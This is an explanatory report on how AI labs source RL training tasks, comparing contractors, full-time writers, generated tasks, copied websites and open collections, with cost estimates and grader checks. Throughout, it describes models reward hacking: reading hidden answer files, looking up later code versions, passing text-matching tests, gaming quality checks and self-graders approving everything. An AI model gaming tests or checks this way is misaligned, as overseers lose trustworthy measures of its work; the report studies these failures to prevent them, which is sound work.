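Coverage is highest in computing and mathematics, where it reaches 29 of 36 occupations. It reaches 5 of 7 legal occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, where many tasks require physical contact with a patient. AI could affect the jobs of lawyers, legal secretaries and court clerks to a similar degree, but coverage is heavy for the lawyers' tasks that AI could affect and minimal for the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks.

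High outside wages can't explain that last gap, because legal secretaries usually earn less than lawyers and a vendor could recruit them more cheaply. More likely, benchmark makers choose large, well-paid occupations first. Mercor finds that a task is more likely to be covered if its occupation has a larger total wage bill.

The map counts benchmarks, almost all with public tasks, and not the private tasks that labs buy for training. A lab may own thousands of tasks based on court clerks' work without outsiders knowing. Mercor also left out benchmarks that models had already mastered and limited the number for each group of jobs, which lowers the count in well-studied fields like programming. It calls the results provisional, but it has an interest in finding gaps because it sells the expertise to fill them. Foody described such gaps when announcing Mercor's latest funding, writing that each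 of more than 800 US occupations contains workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated models.

### Whether experts or managers are scarce

Some people in the trade think recruiting is the easier part. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality are hard. A researcher at a neolab agreed that good supervisors are hard to find, and worried about how to motivate contractors and make sure they check their work and don't simply use a language model. Another founder said their company could earn more if it could make more tasks without lowering their quality.

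The claim is more credible because both a seller and a potential buyer made it, but it doesn't rule out adverse selection. In a market with adverse selection, a vendor would also find plenty of applicants with the right degrees, but too few who write good tasks at the going rate. The vendor would notice this shortage as bad work that reviewers had to catch, and a founder could reasonably describe that as a quality-control problem.

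Vendors describe the labour market in different ways. Mercor's guide for job seekers attributes experts' high pay to a "genuine supply constraint", but the guide is meant to attract those experts, just as a founder's comments about quality control may be meant to attract customers.

A vendor could test whether management is the main problem by moving supervisors between teams and having outsiders check the tasks written before and after the move. If management is the main problem, the same writers should produce better tasks under a better supervisor.

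A shortage of supervisors would also be a recruiting problem, because the people who can tell whether a legal task is sound are often the senior lawyers whom the vendor couldn't afford to hire as writers. But a vendor needs fewer supervisors than writers, so it can pay each of them more.

The job requires more than professional seniority, and a famous lawyer whom a vendor pays $400 an hour may never have seen a model cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees also valued skill at writing prompts, long experience with the latest models and an understanding of how people use a product. One suggested that a heavy user of an AI coding tool might know better than an AI researcher what models can't yet do.

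### Getting more from a few senior hours

A vendor can divide the work so that the senior expert does only what others can't. Suppose a contract task takes ten hours, and that a senior lawyer charges $400 an hour and a junior one $80, to use invented rates. The task costs $4,000 if the senior does everything and $800 if the junior does. It costs $1,280 if the senior spends an hour outlining the task and the main criteria and half an hour reviewing the result, and the junior does the remaining eight and a half hours. Engineers can build the software, which needs little legal knowledge.

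The senior lawyer's work can cover more tasks if they share the same criteria. Five hours writing a guide to judging indemnification clauses would cost $2,000, or $20 a task if the vendor uses it for 100 tasks. But a mistake in the guide would affect all 100 tasks, and a model could learn it as a rule. A second senior lawyer should check the guide before anyone uses it.

Dividing the work can fail if the outline leaves out what the senior lawyer considers obvious. A junior may write a criterion that requires a cap on liability without knowing that no one would accept a cap in that kind of deal. The senior may not notice this in a half-hour review of a finished task with dozens of files. The review will catch more if the senior sees a few of the model's attempts with their scores, because a bad contract with a high score is easier to spot than a missing criterion.

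Short consultations are an even smaller commitment, and a practising doctor can fit one into a free afternoon. In 2026 Medcase's *Breast Radiologist* advert offered certified radiologists $400 for one remote session of about 80 minutes, to evaluate an AI tool for breast ultrasound. That is $300 an hour, slightly more than the average radiologist earns. A lab could pay a specialist for a similar session to compare several attempts at a task and explain which they would accept from a colleague.

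A consultant who leaves after 80 minutes can't repair the task later and has little time to learn how models exploit graders. Someone also has to prepare the questions and turn the answers into a rubric. An intermediate option is to ask the expert for a small piece of finished work. For an earlier project, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering expert questions that took about two hours each, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. A busy scientist could answer one such question a week.

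Material from past jobs can save even more time, since real deal documents already contain the complications that an expert would otherwise have to invent. But it often belongs to someone else. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports Foody's view that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. That may cover a former banker explaining how to check a valuation, but it doesn't cover uploading the bank's spreadsheet. Cases in between, such as rebuilding the spreadsheet from memory, are harder to judge.

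Mercor tells contractors not to share confidential material, according to gadallon, but former employers usually can't see what the contractors submit. Foody acknowledged to TechCrunch that, at Mercor's scale, "there are things that happen". One Mercor advert sought startup co-founders or chief technology officers who could authorize access to their company's working code, and Mercor said a few had agreed. Unlike an ordinary engineer at the company, someone with that authority can license the code, although it may include material that belongs to customers.

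When gadallon wrote, no major lawsuit over this had surfaced. A lab still has reason to be careful, because removing what a trained model has learned from a disputed task is harder than deleting the task. The lab could require the vendor to record where each document came from and who had the right to share it.

Buying the material from the company that owns it is safer. Mercor now offers to help businesses sell their workflow data, and says its software masks more than 60 categories of sensitive identifiers. Masking names may not be enough, since a reader could recognize a large merger from its date and price. An expert also has to check old files before they can serve as reference solutions, because the terms two sides agreed to under a deadline may not be the ones a good lawyer would draft.

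## Employing full-time task writers

A vendor that hires experts by the hour often gets only a few hours a week from each. Some firms instead employ people to write tasks full-time. One such firm is Mechanize, a San Francisco company that sells software engineering environments to the leading AI labs. It has published an argument for employing task writers and a description of how its own writers work.

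### The argument for permanent staff

*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), an essay by Mechanize's founders, argues that AI has outgrown the old way of making training data. Early models needed simple examples, which low-paid contractors could supply in bulk. Newer models have mastered the basics but struggle with long jobs, such as managing a large software project. The founders think that only skilled specialists working full-time can teach models to do these jobs, because even highly skilled contractors don't build up enough context if they work sporadically.

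Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's computer systems running. A task that checks only whether a system works under controlled conditions misses most of this job, because the system also has to handle component failures, growing demand and attacks. A writer with an afternoon to create a task may test only the obvious cases and leave out problems that someone who has run such systems would expect. Besiroglu and colleagues say that building these tasks takes careful attention over months, because the engineering work itself takes that long.

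They also point out that AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play the board game Go, while GPT-3, which learned from text, could write essays and translate. This is a good argument that training data matter, but it has no bearing on whether the people who make the data should be employees.

The argument for full-time staff is about continuity, which a contractor working full-time for six months could also provide. In a now-closed job advert, *RL Environments Specialist*, xAI offered $100 to $200 an hour to engineers who would take charge of whole environments, including the software, tasks and graders. xAI didn't specify whether they would be employees, but said it might consider top performers for its technical staff.

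The founders sell tasks written by full-time engineers, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. Perrigo (2025) replied to it in TIME with *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* He had earlier reported on contractors in Kenya who moderated content for Meta, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. He agreed that the big money had moved to expert data but disputed that low-paid data work was disappearing. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him that their number wasn't falling but "quite the opposite." Many people who used to moderate content or label data now check whether AI models are working as planned.

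The work Perrigo describes is very different from writing long tasks, so this evidence contradicts the essay's title more than its argument. The success of vendors that use skilled contractors is a bigger problem for the founders' argument. Labs have kept buying heavily from Mercor since the essay appeared, so they clearly still think contractors' work is worth the money. But most of what they buy is probably much shorter than the tasks the founders had in mind.

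### How Mechanize makes a task

In an undated description of the job, Mechanize says that one engineer is responsible for each task from the idea to the final checks. Almost anything an engineer struggles to get a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs code) to do could become a task, but it is usually quicker to find a specific weakness in current models and build a task around it. The best tasks are difficult in several ways. For example, a model might have to question a simulated colleague to track down a subtle display bug. New engineers tend to underestimate the agents, and Mechanize advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

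The engineer then builds a grader, usually a set of coded tests plus a rubric for an AI model to apply. The tests are reliable, but the prompt has to specify everything they check. The AI model can accept a wider range of solutions but may score the same work differently each time.

A task takes about a week, most of it spent on repeated checking. The engineer has frontier models attempt the task, looks for mistakes in the grader, corrects them and tries again. A single attempt can take a long time, so an engineer may start a second task while waiting. The engineers write little code themselves and instead direct coding agents to build features, write tests and analyse the attempts. This saves time, but an agent that writes tests may overlook the same mistakes as the model being tested.

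Finally, the engineer has to explain why frontier models fail the task, using evidence from many attempts. This helps catch tasks that are impossible or badly graded.

One kind of failure Mechanize likes to see is a model ignoring the conventions of the code it is working on. Suppose an application stores its text separately so that it can be translated, and the model types English text directly into the page. The prompt may not have mentioned translation, but the model could have learned the convention by reading the existing code. Another fair failure is a model making an important design choice without asking the people affected, when they wouldn't have approved it.

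In one unfair failure, the prompt asked the model to push its work to the main branch (the main version of the code). The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to that copy's main branch. The grader checked only the original repository, found no changes and gave a score of zero. Training on that score could discourage any good code in the attempt. Naming the repository in the prompt would probably have prevented the problem. In another case, the grader required a specific parameter name that the model had no way to determine.

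Mechanize says rigorous checking distinguishes its tasks from public benchmarks scraped from open-source code, but it doesn't report how many of its tasks turn out to be faulty.

A week per task is also much less than the months of attention that the founders' essay calls for. The two are partly compatible, because an engineer who spends a year writing weeklong tasks learns a lot about how models fail. Mechanize also expects future tasks to be complex enough to need teams of engineers. But spending a week on each task doesn't require full-time employees, since a contractor could be given the same amount of time.

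### Cost and capacity

Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for software engineers, plus equity and a bonus. An engineer who finishes a task a week, with seven weeks a year for holidays and abandoned ideas, makes about 45 tasks a year. Each task then costs about $6,700 to $8,900 in salary. If benefits, managers, office space and the cost of running models add another 50 percent (an invented figure), a task costs between $10,000 and $13,300.

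Bonuses can raise the cost further. In its job advert *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, Mechanize offers a $300,000 base salary and says top performers can earn over $300,000 more in bonuses. An engineer who earned $600,000 would have to make 90 tasks a year to keep the cost at $6,700 each.

Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, according to people who spoke to Barber and Denain, although complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. A firm with Mechanize's costs therefore has to charge far more than usual or sell the same task to several labs. A task that cost $10,000 to make would break even if five labs each paid $2,000 for it.

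The cost is high mostly because of the time spent on each task. An engineer on the lower salary who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year earns about $167 an hour, not much more than the $150 an hour in Foody's example of a ten-hour task. At Foody's rate, a contractor who spent 40 hours on a task would cost $6,000, and Mercor would charge $8,000 for it at the same percentage margin.

Cheaper contractors could change the comparison. At $120 an hour, the top rate for software engineers in the adverts that Bloomberg described, 40 hours cost $4,800. The employee's task costs 39 percent more, so to match the contractors' cost per sound task, employees would need a share of sound tasks 39 percent higher, or about 83 percent if the contractors' share were 60 percent. If the contractors' share were above 72 percent, even employees who never made a mistake would cost more per sound task. This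 calculation leaves out overheads on both sides and assumes that faulty tasks are worthless but do no harm. If they also damage the model or waste expensive compute, as Mechanize argues cheap tasks do, the case for employees is stronger.

A small firm also can't make many tasks this way. Mechanize has about 35 people, including staff who don't write tasks. Even if all of them did, they would finish about 130 a month. Foody thought some frontier labs might buy 50,000 a month, about 380 times as many. At Mechanize's pace, filling an order that size would take more than 13,000 engineers and cost $4 billion a year in salaries.

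The large orders probably contain much quicker tasks, so this exaggerates the difference. But even at two hours per task, 35 people could make only about 2,600 a month, or 5 percent of the order. A firm like Mechanize is better suited to a lab that wants a few hundred difficult tasks than to one that needs broad coverage.

### What employment rewards

An employer benefits when its writers learn from their mistakes. An engineer who discovers that models can read a hidden answer file can avoid that fault in the next 40 tasks. A contractor who leaves after two weeks takes that knowledge with them. An employee is also more likely to be available when a lab reports a fault months later, and the firm knows who wrote the task.

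Employers also have more reason to test applicants carefully. Mechanize's *How we interview software engineers* describes a five-hour process, compared with 20 minutes for Mercor's AI interview. Applicants have three hours to build a web application, preferably with AI tools, and then spend an hour answering an engineer's questions about the code. Mechanize says it changed the process as it learned which interviews predicted job performance. A vendor with high contractor turnover would find it harder to learn which interviews work.

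But performance at Mechanize mostly means the number of tasks an engineer ships each month. The company says this makes productivity fairly easy to measure. It is much harder to measure whether a grader would withstand a stronger model. An engineer who is behind near the end of the month can save the most time by checking less, because checking takes the longest. If Mechanize judges its interviews by how many tasks new engineers later ship, it may also end up hiring people who are fast but not careful.

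Mechanize has some protection against this. Someone reviews every task, and managers check in daily with new engineers and once or twice a week with established ones. Reviewers can also question specific claims in the written explanation of models' failures. But whoever writes that explanation wants the task approved, and Mechanize is trying to automate parts of the checking to save reviewers' time. A fairer measure of output would deduct tasks later found to be faulty, though the firm would need labs to report the faults.

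Employment therefore changes the moral hazard but doesn't remove it, because an employee may skip checks to earn a bonus, just as a contractor may to meet a target time. Mechanize doesn't expect its engineers to work more than a 40-hour week, so they at least get paid for the time they spend checking.

### Which tasks such a firm will write

Engineers at Mechanize have a lot of freedom to choose their tasks, as long as each one exposes an important weakness in current frontier models. They will naturally prefer tasks that they can grade themselves. Mechanize eventually wants to automate all valuable work, but for now it focuses on software engineering. A software engineer can tell whether a bug fix is good but can't usually tell whether a doctor chose the right treatment or a contract protects the client. To write tasks in medicine or law, the firm would have to hire doctors and lawyers,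 either full-time or as contractors, which would bring back the recruiting problems it avoids in software.

Counting tasks also affects which software tasks get written. An engineer who spends two months on one task could have made eight or nine ordinary ones in that time. Unless the firm gives extra credit for long tasks, its engineers will tend to choose work that fits into a week, even though its founders say that models most need to learn long jobs.

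Mechanize is also willing to hire new graduates with no professional software experience. These graduates may be very good at noticing where a model takes shortcuts, but they are less likely to know how a system fails after three years of use, which is the kind of knowledge the founders described in their infrastructure example.

### The labs' own teams

A lab that employs its own task writers saves the vendor's margin and keeps its training plans secret. Its team can also see what happens when a model trains on the tasks they write. Mechanize doesn't train models, so its engineers can study how a model attempts a task but not how training on it changes the model.

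Anthropic's advert for a *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* offers $350,000 to $850,000 for choosing valuable tasks, designing the rewards, managing outside vendors and measuring the effect on the model's performance. Its advert for a *Research Engineer, Universes* offers $500,000 to $850,000 for building long, realistic environments in which a model has to deal with interruptions and ambiguous instructions. Both ranges start above Mechanize's lowest salary, so labs may be able to hire away a vendor's best writers, although Mechanize's bonuses could close the gap.

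These salaries make it expensive for a lab to have its own staff write ordinary tasks by hand. An employee who writes 45 tasks a year would cost about $7,800 per task on a salary of $350,000, and about $18,900 on a salary of $850,000. In Foody's example, the vendor's margin was a quarter of the price. A lab that paid its own staff to do the vendor's work would save that margin but could easily lose more than it saved.

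Anthropic's job advert *Software Engineer, RL Data* suggests that such people could also build the systems others use to make and check tasks. The salary is $320,000 to $485,000. One of the team's projects is to cut the time from a rough idea to a checked task "from days to hours". If an engineer on $350,000 could make ten tasks a week this way, the salary cost would fall to less than $800 per task. Another project is to let a busy expert check a task in under five minutes, which would cost at most about $33 per task for a senior lawyer who charges $400 an hour.

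The advert describes what the team hopes to do. Five minutes is very little time for the lawyer to judge a task with dozens of files, even if they also see some scored attempts. The advert also says that models have learned to game some of Anthropic's quality checks, so the team has to make those checks harder to exploit too.

Anthropic is building more in-house, but it also wants the team to take on new data vendors. Vendors can staff a large project faster. Invisible Technologies' *Why frontier labs outsource RL environments* also argues that in-house teams can cover programming and mathematics but can't hire enough people for healthcare, law, finance and dozens of other fields.

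Invisible Technologies' *Build vs buy RL environments* argues that few people outside technical fields have both senior expertise and the skill to build environments. Invisible is a vendor and gains if labs outsource, but the shortage is plausible. It matters less if a lab pairs a part-time doctor with a full-time engineer, since neither needs both skills.

The poor quality of data on the market may be another reason to build in-house. In *The data industry is still immature*, tomwong001 reports second-hand that Chinese labs find purchased data relatively poor and usually prefer to make their own. If this is true, it resembles Akerlof's market for lemons. But these labs may also make more of their own data simply because engineers in China cost less.

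### Employees compared with contractors

Neither Besiroglu and colleagues nor Barber and Denain compare the quality of employees' tasks with that of contractors' tasks, and Mechanize's accounts of its own work don't either. The case for employing task writers is based on plausible incentives and claims by a firm that employs them.

Even if a lab found fewer faults in Mechanize's tasks than in a contractor vendor's, it wouldn't know whether full-time employment was the reason. Mechanize's engineers spend about a week on each task, while a contractor may get only a few hours. A fairer test would give both groups the same brief, hours, tools and reviewers. Even then, the employees might do better only because Mechanize had recruited more capable people.

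A vendor could avoid this last problem by offering permanent jobs to a random selection of its regular contractors and comparing their tasks with the other contractors' tasks six months later. The comparison would have to include those who turned the job down, since the best contractors might decline because they have better offers elsewhere.

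## Using generated, copied or shared tasks

An engineer at Mechanize takes about a week to make a task, while a program can make one in under four minutes. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks for models that operate desktop software, for $0.93 to $1.01 per task that passes its checks. Most vendors charge $200 to $2,000 per task.

A vendor that pays little may attract writers who can't earn more elsewhere. A low price for generated tasks doesn't create this problem, because a program doesn't choose where to work based on pay. A lab that runs the program itself also isn't buying from a seller who knows more than it does. Generated tasks can still be bad, usually because the checks are weak. At $1 each, a lab could throw away 199 of every 200 tasks and still pay only $200 for the one it kept, as long as it could tell which one to keep.

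### How a program makes a task

A lab might want tasks in which a model repairs a web server. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains the usual steps with a similar example.

1. The program picks a seed, which gives the task its subject. This could be a web page about servers, a software manual or an entry in a list of topics.
2. A language model turns the seed into a task. One good method is to break something that works. The program sets up a server, confirms that it responds, and changes its configuration so that it returns an error. The prompt asks for a repair.
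3. The program builds the environment and runs it. If the build fails, the language model reads the error message and tries again.
4. The program adds a grader and a reference solution. Here the grader can be the original check that the server responds, and the solution is to undo the change.
5. The program tests the grader. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection says that the reference solution had to pass five times out of five, and doing nothing had to fail five times out of five.
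6. A strong model attempts the task several times. The program discards tasks that the model never solves, since they may be impossible, and those it always solves.

The last step can remove many tasks. A system called Endless Terminals gave a frontier model 16 attempts at each task that had survived the build stage, and the model never solved about half of them. Some of these were probably sound but too hard. A lab that discards unsolved tasks has trouble generating tasks beyond the ability of the best model it can use.

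The order of the steps also matters, because a model that solves the task before writing the grader may just describe its own answer. In *HERA* (2026), the grading rules are written before a separate model attempts the task. *HERA* then replays the successful attempt and tests whether the grader rejects incorrect outcomes.

Even then, the reference solution and the grader can share a mistake, as *UI-Mate* (2026) points out. If the generating model wrongly counts sales tax as "revenue", it will do so in both the solution and the grader, and the automatic check will pass. This is also a reason for some caution about *SCALECUA*'s cost of $1 a task. Its graders ran without errors 94.5 percent of the time, but they could still have given wrong scores.

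### Tasks from public code

In public code repositories, people have already done the most expensive part of making a task. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, often contains a bug fix and new tests, and links to a description of the bug. No lab paid the programmers who wrote these, so the low cost of the resulting task is not evidence of how skilled they are.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba turned pull requests into tasks. Alibaba started with 33.3 million pull requests and kept about 1 million that had tests, a manageable size and, in most cases, a linked description. An AI agent then tried to install each project and write a script to test the fix, and succeeded for 75.9 percent of these candidates. Adding some pull requests that had no linked description brought the total to 807,693 tasks, or 2.4 percent of the original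 pool.

Each script had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Some scripts did this without running the code, by searching the source files for the text of the fix. A model could pass such a grader by typing the right words in the right file. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect the scripts and reject the fake ones. On a test set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that could tell the two versions apart for 85 percent of the pull requests, but scripts that did so with a real test for only 77.8 percent. An AI agent that builds tasks therefore needs checking, much as a hurried contractor does, because it may take shortcuts.

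Other faults remained. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tests didn't match the descriptions. Borrowed tests are prone to this because the programmer wrote them to check one particular fix rather than every possible fix. Chen and colleagues built an AI judge to look for such faults, but it agreed with human labels only 79 percent of the time.

The tasks were still useful. RL on them raised the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model, from about 32 percent to a peak of 42 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software bugs. In another experiment, training a larger model on 500,000 successful trajectories from these environments raised its score on the same benchmark from about 31 percent to more than 46 percent. Neither experiment compared these tasks with tasks written by people, so we can't tell from them which kind is better.

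Building environments automatically also affects which tasks end up in a collection. Alibaba's own building model succeeded on 85 percent of Python projects in the test set but only 57.5 percent of C and C++ projects, which are harder to install. C and C++ projects made up less than 5 percent of the final collection. Better tools can reduce these failures. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes improvements that raised the share of successful builds from 16.5 to 57.2 percent and produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages. A smaller effort for the Chinese model *GLM-5* (2026) produced over 10,000 environments.

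A lab that runs out of suitable pull requests can make new tasks from the same code. SWE-smith, which Kourabi and Patel describe, inserts bugs and keeps those that make at least one test fail. Reflection had an agent remove a whole feature and ask for it to be restored, which gives larger tasks. *CodeMidas* (2026) needs only the source code, and its agent writes hidden tests for functions it finds there.

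With all these methods, the answer may already exist somewhere the model can find it. Models have cheated by looking up later versions of a repository, so Reflection deleted the later history and had other agents search for surviving copies of the removed code. The original programmers have no reason to do this work, and may not know that the task exists. The lab that trains on the tasks has to find the faults itself, and it benefits directly from fixing them.

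### Copied websites

A copy of a website lets a model practise shopping or booking without making real purchases. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. The buyer pays once and can reuse the copy for later models. Copies of more complex products cost more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of software like Slack.

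A lab researcher, speaking from the buyers' side rather than as a rival seller, told Barber and Denain that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful" (that is, have an AI write it with little checking).

Akerlof's account of used cars fits copied websites unusually well. A buyer can see at once whether a copy looks like the original, but has to click through it to learn whether the filters work or whether a cancelled order stays cancelled. A seller can therefore save money on the parts that don't show up in a demonstration.

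*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much appearance and function can differ. In its system, one AI agent explores a real website and builds a working copy, and a second agent checks the copy against the original. The system produced 244 copies. For the 84 sites with cost records, the AI models cost an average of $2.63 a site, excluding some model calls and the cost of running the system.

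They compared five of these copies with WebHarbor's, which people had built with the help of coding agents. Human judges who didn't know which was which preferred the appearance of the automatic copies on 12 of 14 pages and called the other two ties. But the automatic copies passed 19 of 30 tests of whether the sites worked, while WebHarbor's passed 23, so a buyer who judged by screenshots would have picked the less functional copies.

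The records also show why the building agent shouldn't be the only one to check its work. In 229 pairs of reports, its own checks passed 219 times, but the second agent found real differences from the original in 39 pairs.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, another small model, to imitate 5,856 trajectories from the copied sites. After training, it solved 31 of 91 tasks on one outside benchmark, up from 22. On another, its overall score rose from 16.4 to 29.7 percent. It got worse at that benchmark's information lookup tasks, but many of its answers there failed only because of their format. So cheap copies can be useful for training even when some of their functions don't work, at least when the model imitates only successful attempts. Broken functions may do more harm in RL, because the model can discover and exploit them.

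Firms that sell copied websites have a reason to fix faults if they hope for another order. But when a site is a one-time purchase, the buyer loses more from a fault than the seller does, because it affects every later model trained on the site. The original site's owner has no reason to help fix the copy and may object to it. Xie and colleagues warn that a public website's text, images and branding may still be under copyright, so a lab that buys a copy should ask what rights come with it.

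### Open collections and off-the-shelf sets

Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish an environment or use someone else's. It also pays bounties for building environments it has listed, such as versions of well-known benchmarks or tasks based on textbook questions. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, two Prime Intellect staff members describe the contributors as students, small specialist labs and a residency group of about 15 people, some of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere.

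The most popular environments tend to be the examples in Prime Intellect's documentation, including the word game Wordle. In another popular environment, a model searches Wikipedia, and companies adapt it by substituting their own documents. These environments are good for learning and for testing a training system, but frontier labs have little use for Wordle.

Many users keep their own environments private and use the public ones for comparison. That could cause mild adverse selection, because firms can sell valuable environments or use them to gain an advantage, but lose little by giving away mediocre ones. But some medical AI labs publish environments to earn doctors' trust, which a faulty environment would undermine.

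Someone who builds an environment for a bounty has little reason to maintain it after getting paid. A user who finds a fault can fix it for everyone but doesn't have to, and fixing only their own copy takes less effort.

Reflection's experience suggests that open tasks become less useful as a model improves. The company started with several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the open tasks were valuable early on but later needed extensive filtering, and the open terminal tasks weren't good enough to use. It describes vendors' tasks as good and difficult "but expensive". It says Reflection's own generators provided the combination of quality, difficulty and scale the company wanted, though Reflection may be biased towards its own tools.

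Its model, Beam, improved throughout the training run. In the last fifth, its score on the software benchmark DeepSWE rose from 35 to 41 percent. But tasks from all three sources went into the same run, so the improvement doesn't show which source helped most.

Vendors' off-the-shelf sets are a compromise between open and custom tasks. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that Mercor had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in sets it sells to several customers, mostly neolabs. Buyers share the cost of making the tasks, and exclusive rights cost several times as much.

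A vendor that expects more buyers has a reason to fix faults in its tasks, but it has to hear about them first. A lab that finds a weak grader in a shared set might prefer to remove the task without telling the vendor, since a report would also help its competitors. If nobody reports the problem, several labs' models may learn to exploit the same grader. A vendor could encourage reports by offering a refund or a replacement for each confirmed fault.

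### Records of real work

A company's own records can supply tasks that people had to do in practice. Kourabi and Patel say that data from users lets small firms like Cursor, which makes a code editor, train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Prime Intellect's Johannes Hagemann cited Cursor's Composer 1 as a model trained inside the product. Google could do something similar with Google Docs and Sheets, which hundreds of millions of people use.

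These firms have the strongest reason to fix faults. If Cursor trains its model on bad tasks, its own customers get worse code and may leave. A software maker that helps a lab build a copy of its product also benefits if the lab's model uses that product well. But a company that sells its old records, as in micro1's $1 billion buying programme, gains nothing from repairing them after the sale. Some software makers don't want to cooperate. Amazon, for example, has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

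Even perfect records don't include a grader. An archive may contain an expense claim and the clerk's decision to approve it, but it doesn't show whether the clerk was right or whether another clerk could reasonably have asked for a receipt. A programmer who keeps a suggested change has given it a rough grade, but may have missed a bug.

Reflection had this problem with questions from online science forums. Few were ready to use, because the posts had no official answer and often asked for an explanation. A model rewrote the questions, for instance turning a request to derive a disk's moment of inertia into a question about the final formula. It then took a reference answer from the replies. Another model solved each question several times. If its answers agreed with each other but not with the reference, the reference was probably wrong.

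For office tasks, Reflection started from real professional documents on the web. An AI agent added supporting files, wrote instructions in the voice of a manager, and produced a reference answer and a rubric. The task and the grader were still as artificial as those in the server example.

### Can a model write its own grader?

Foody roughly guessed that if a model writes a rubric to catch its own mistakes, half the criteria might be wrong. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a rubric with four criteria would be entirely right about 6 percent of the time.

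Research on rubrics gives him some support. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test on 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs of answers. Judges chose the better answer 27 percent more accurately, on average, with rubrics written by people than with ones written by models. The models' rubrics gave too much weight to features like length and format, and more computing time didn't close the gap. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly finds that models without special training miss much of the clinical detail in experts' medical rubrics.

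Letting a model grade itself can be even worse. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that a model trained both to answer and to check its answers can drift towards approving everything. In a *PhysEvolve* (2026) experiment, a model trained on automatically generated physics problems got partial credit for close answers. On one type of problem, it earned an average reward of 0.37 without getting one answer exactly right in 100 rounds of training. On others, it learned to give safe answers, such as the middle value on a list.

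Some models learn from tasks they make themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a model learns to pose and solve problems without any human tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) finds that a strict filter on which tasks enter training kept such a system stable under every reward the researchers tried, and that none of those rewards prevented collapse without the filter. Training collapsed with 40 percent noise, even though the grader still scored correct answers higher on average. A grader like that would normally be enough for a model to improve on a fixed set of tasks, but here bad tasks also influenced which tasks the model proposed next.

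These results make sense together if a task's quality depends on whether its maker has information that the solver lacks. A program that breaks a server can record which line it changed, and one that removes a feature has the original code. Either program can produce a good grader without being more capable than the model it trains. A model that writes a legal task and then a rubric for it has only the information it would have as the solver. Foody's exception for a stronger model that writes tasks for a weaker one also fits, so labs behind the frontier can benefit more from generated tasks than the leading labs can.

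The same AI agent wrote the task, the rubric and the model answer for each of Reflection's office tasks, so all three could contain the same mistake. Reflection first had the tasks checked by a judge from the same model family as the agent that wrote them. Models from a different family then voted on the tasks that passed, and approved only about 42 percent. Either the first judge had missed faults in more than half of the tasks it passed, or the second check was too strict. Among other checks, Reflection then had agents read the rubric and try to earn credit without doing the job. It used the remaining tasks in training, so it evidently thought that heavy filtering could make such rubrics good enough. A contractor who secretly has a chatbot write a rubric skips these checks and still charges an expert's rate.

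### Which kinds of work suit cheap tasks

Programming is the best case, because tests can run the code and past fixes prove that a task is possible. Tasks that end in a change to a database or file system are nearly as good. Mathematics problems work well when they have a short answer. Reflection removed questions that asked for a proof or had answers a model could guess, such as yes or no. Foody adds cybersecurity, where one model can attack a system while another defends it.

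Mechanical checking leaves out work that a program can't score. For example, a test suite rarely detects that code is hard to maintain. A lab that relied only on generated tasks would train its model on many short answers and few persuasive reports.

Adding more tasks of the same kind also brings smaller and smaller gains. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes a system called Agent-World whose average score roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then levelled off. Generated tasks can also get too easy. By the end of Beam's training, the model could solve most of the web-search questions that one of Reflection's generators produced.

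Much office work falls between these cases. A program can check the totals in a financial model but not whether the assumptions are sensible. Law and medicine depend even more on judgement, so the cheapest reasonable approach there may be to generate the files and pay experts to write the criteria. *RubricRAG* suggests a way to use less of the experts' time. A model wrote rubrics more like an expert's when it could see ones that people had written for similar questions, and training it on such rubrics helped even more. A hospital specialist could therefore write a few dozen rubrics and then correct the model's drafts. However, a rubric that resembles an expert's may still be easy to exploit.

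## Testing tasks before accepting them

A lab needs to check tasks before training on them, no matter who made them. The buyers and sellers Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about resistance to reward hacking. A neolab researcher called it "the minimum", and a founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

They also want tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Several gave a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They want a range of difficulty too. One suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0, 5 and 30 percent of the time, since those at zero become learnable as training goes on. Once the pass rate on a task reaches about 70 percent, a lab might replace it with a harder one.

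### The reference solution and a blind solve

A lab can begin by running the vendor's reference solution on its own computers. If the grader rejects the solution, one of the two is wrong or the environment is broken. The lab should run the solution several times without internet access, because some faults depend on timing or on outside websites. It should also submit an attempt that does nothing and check that the grader rejects it.

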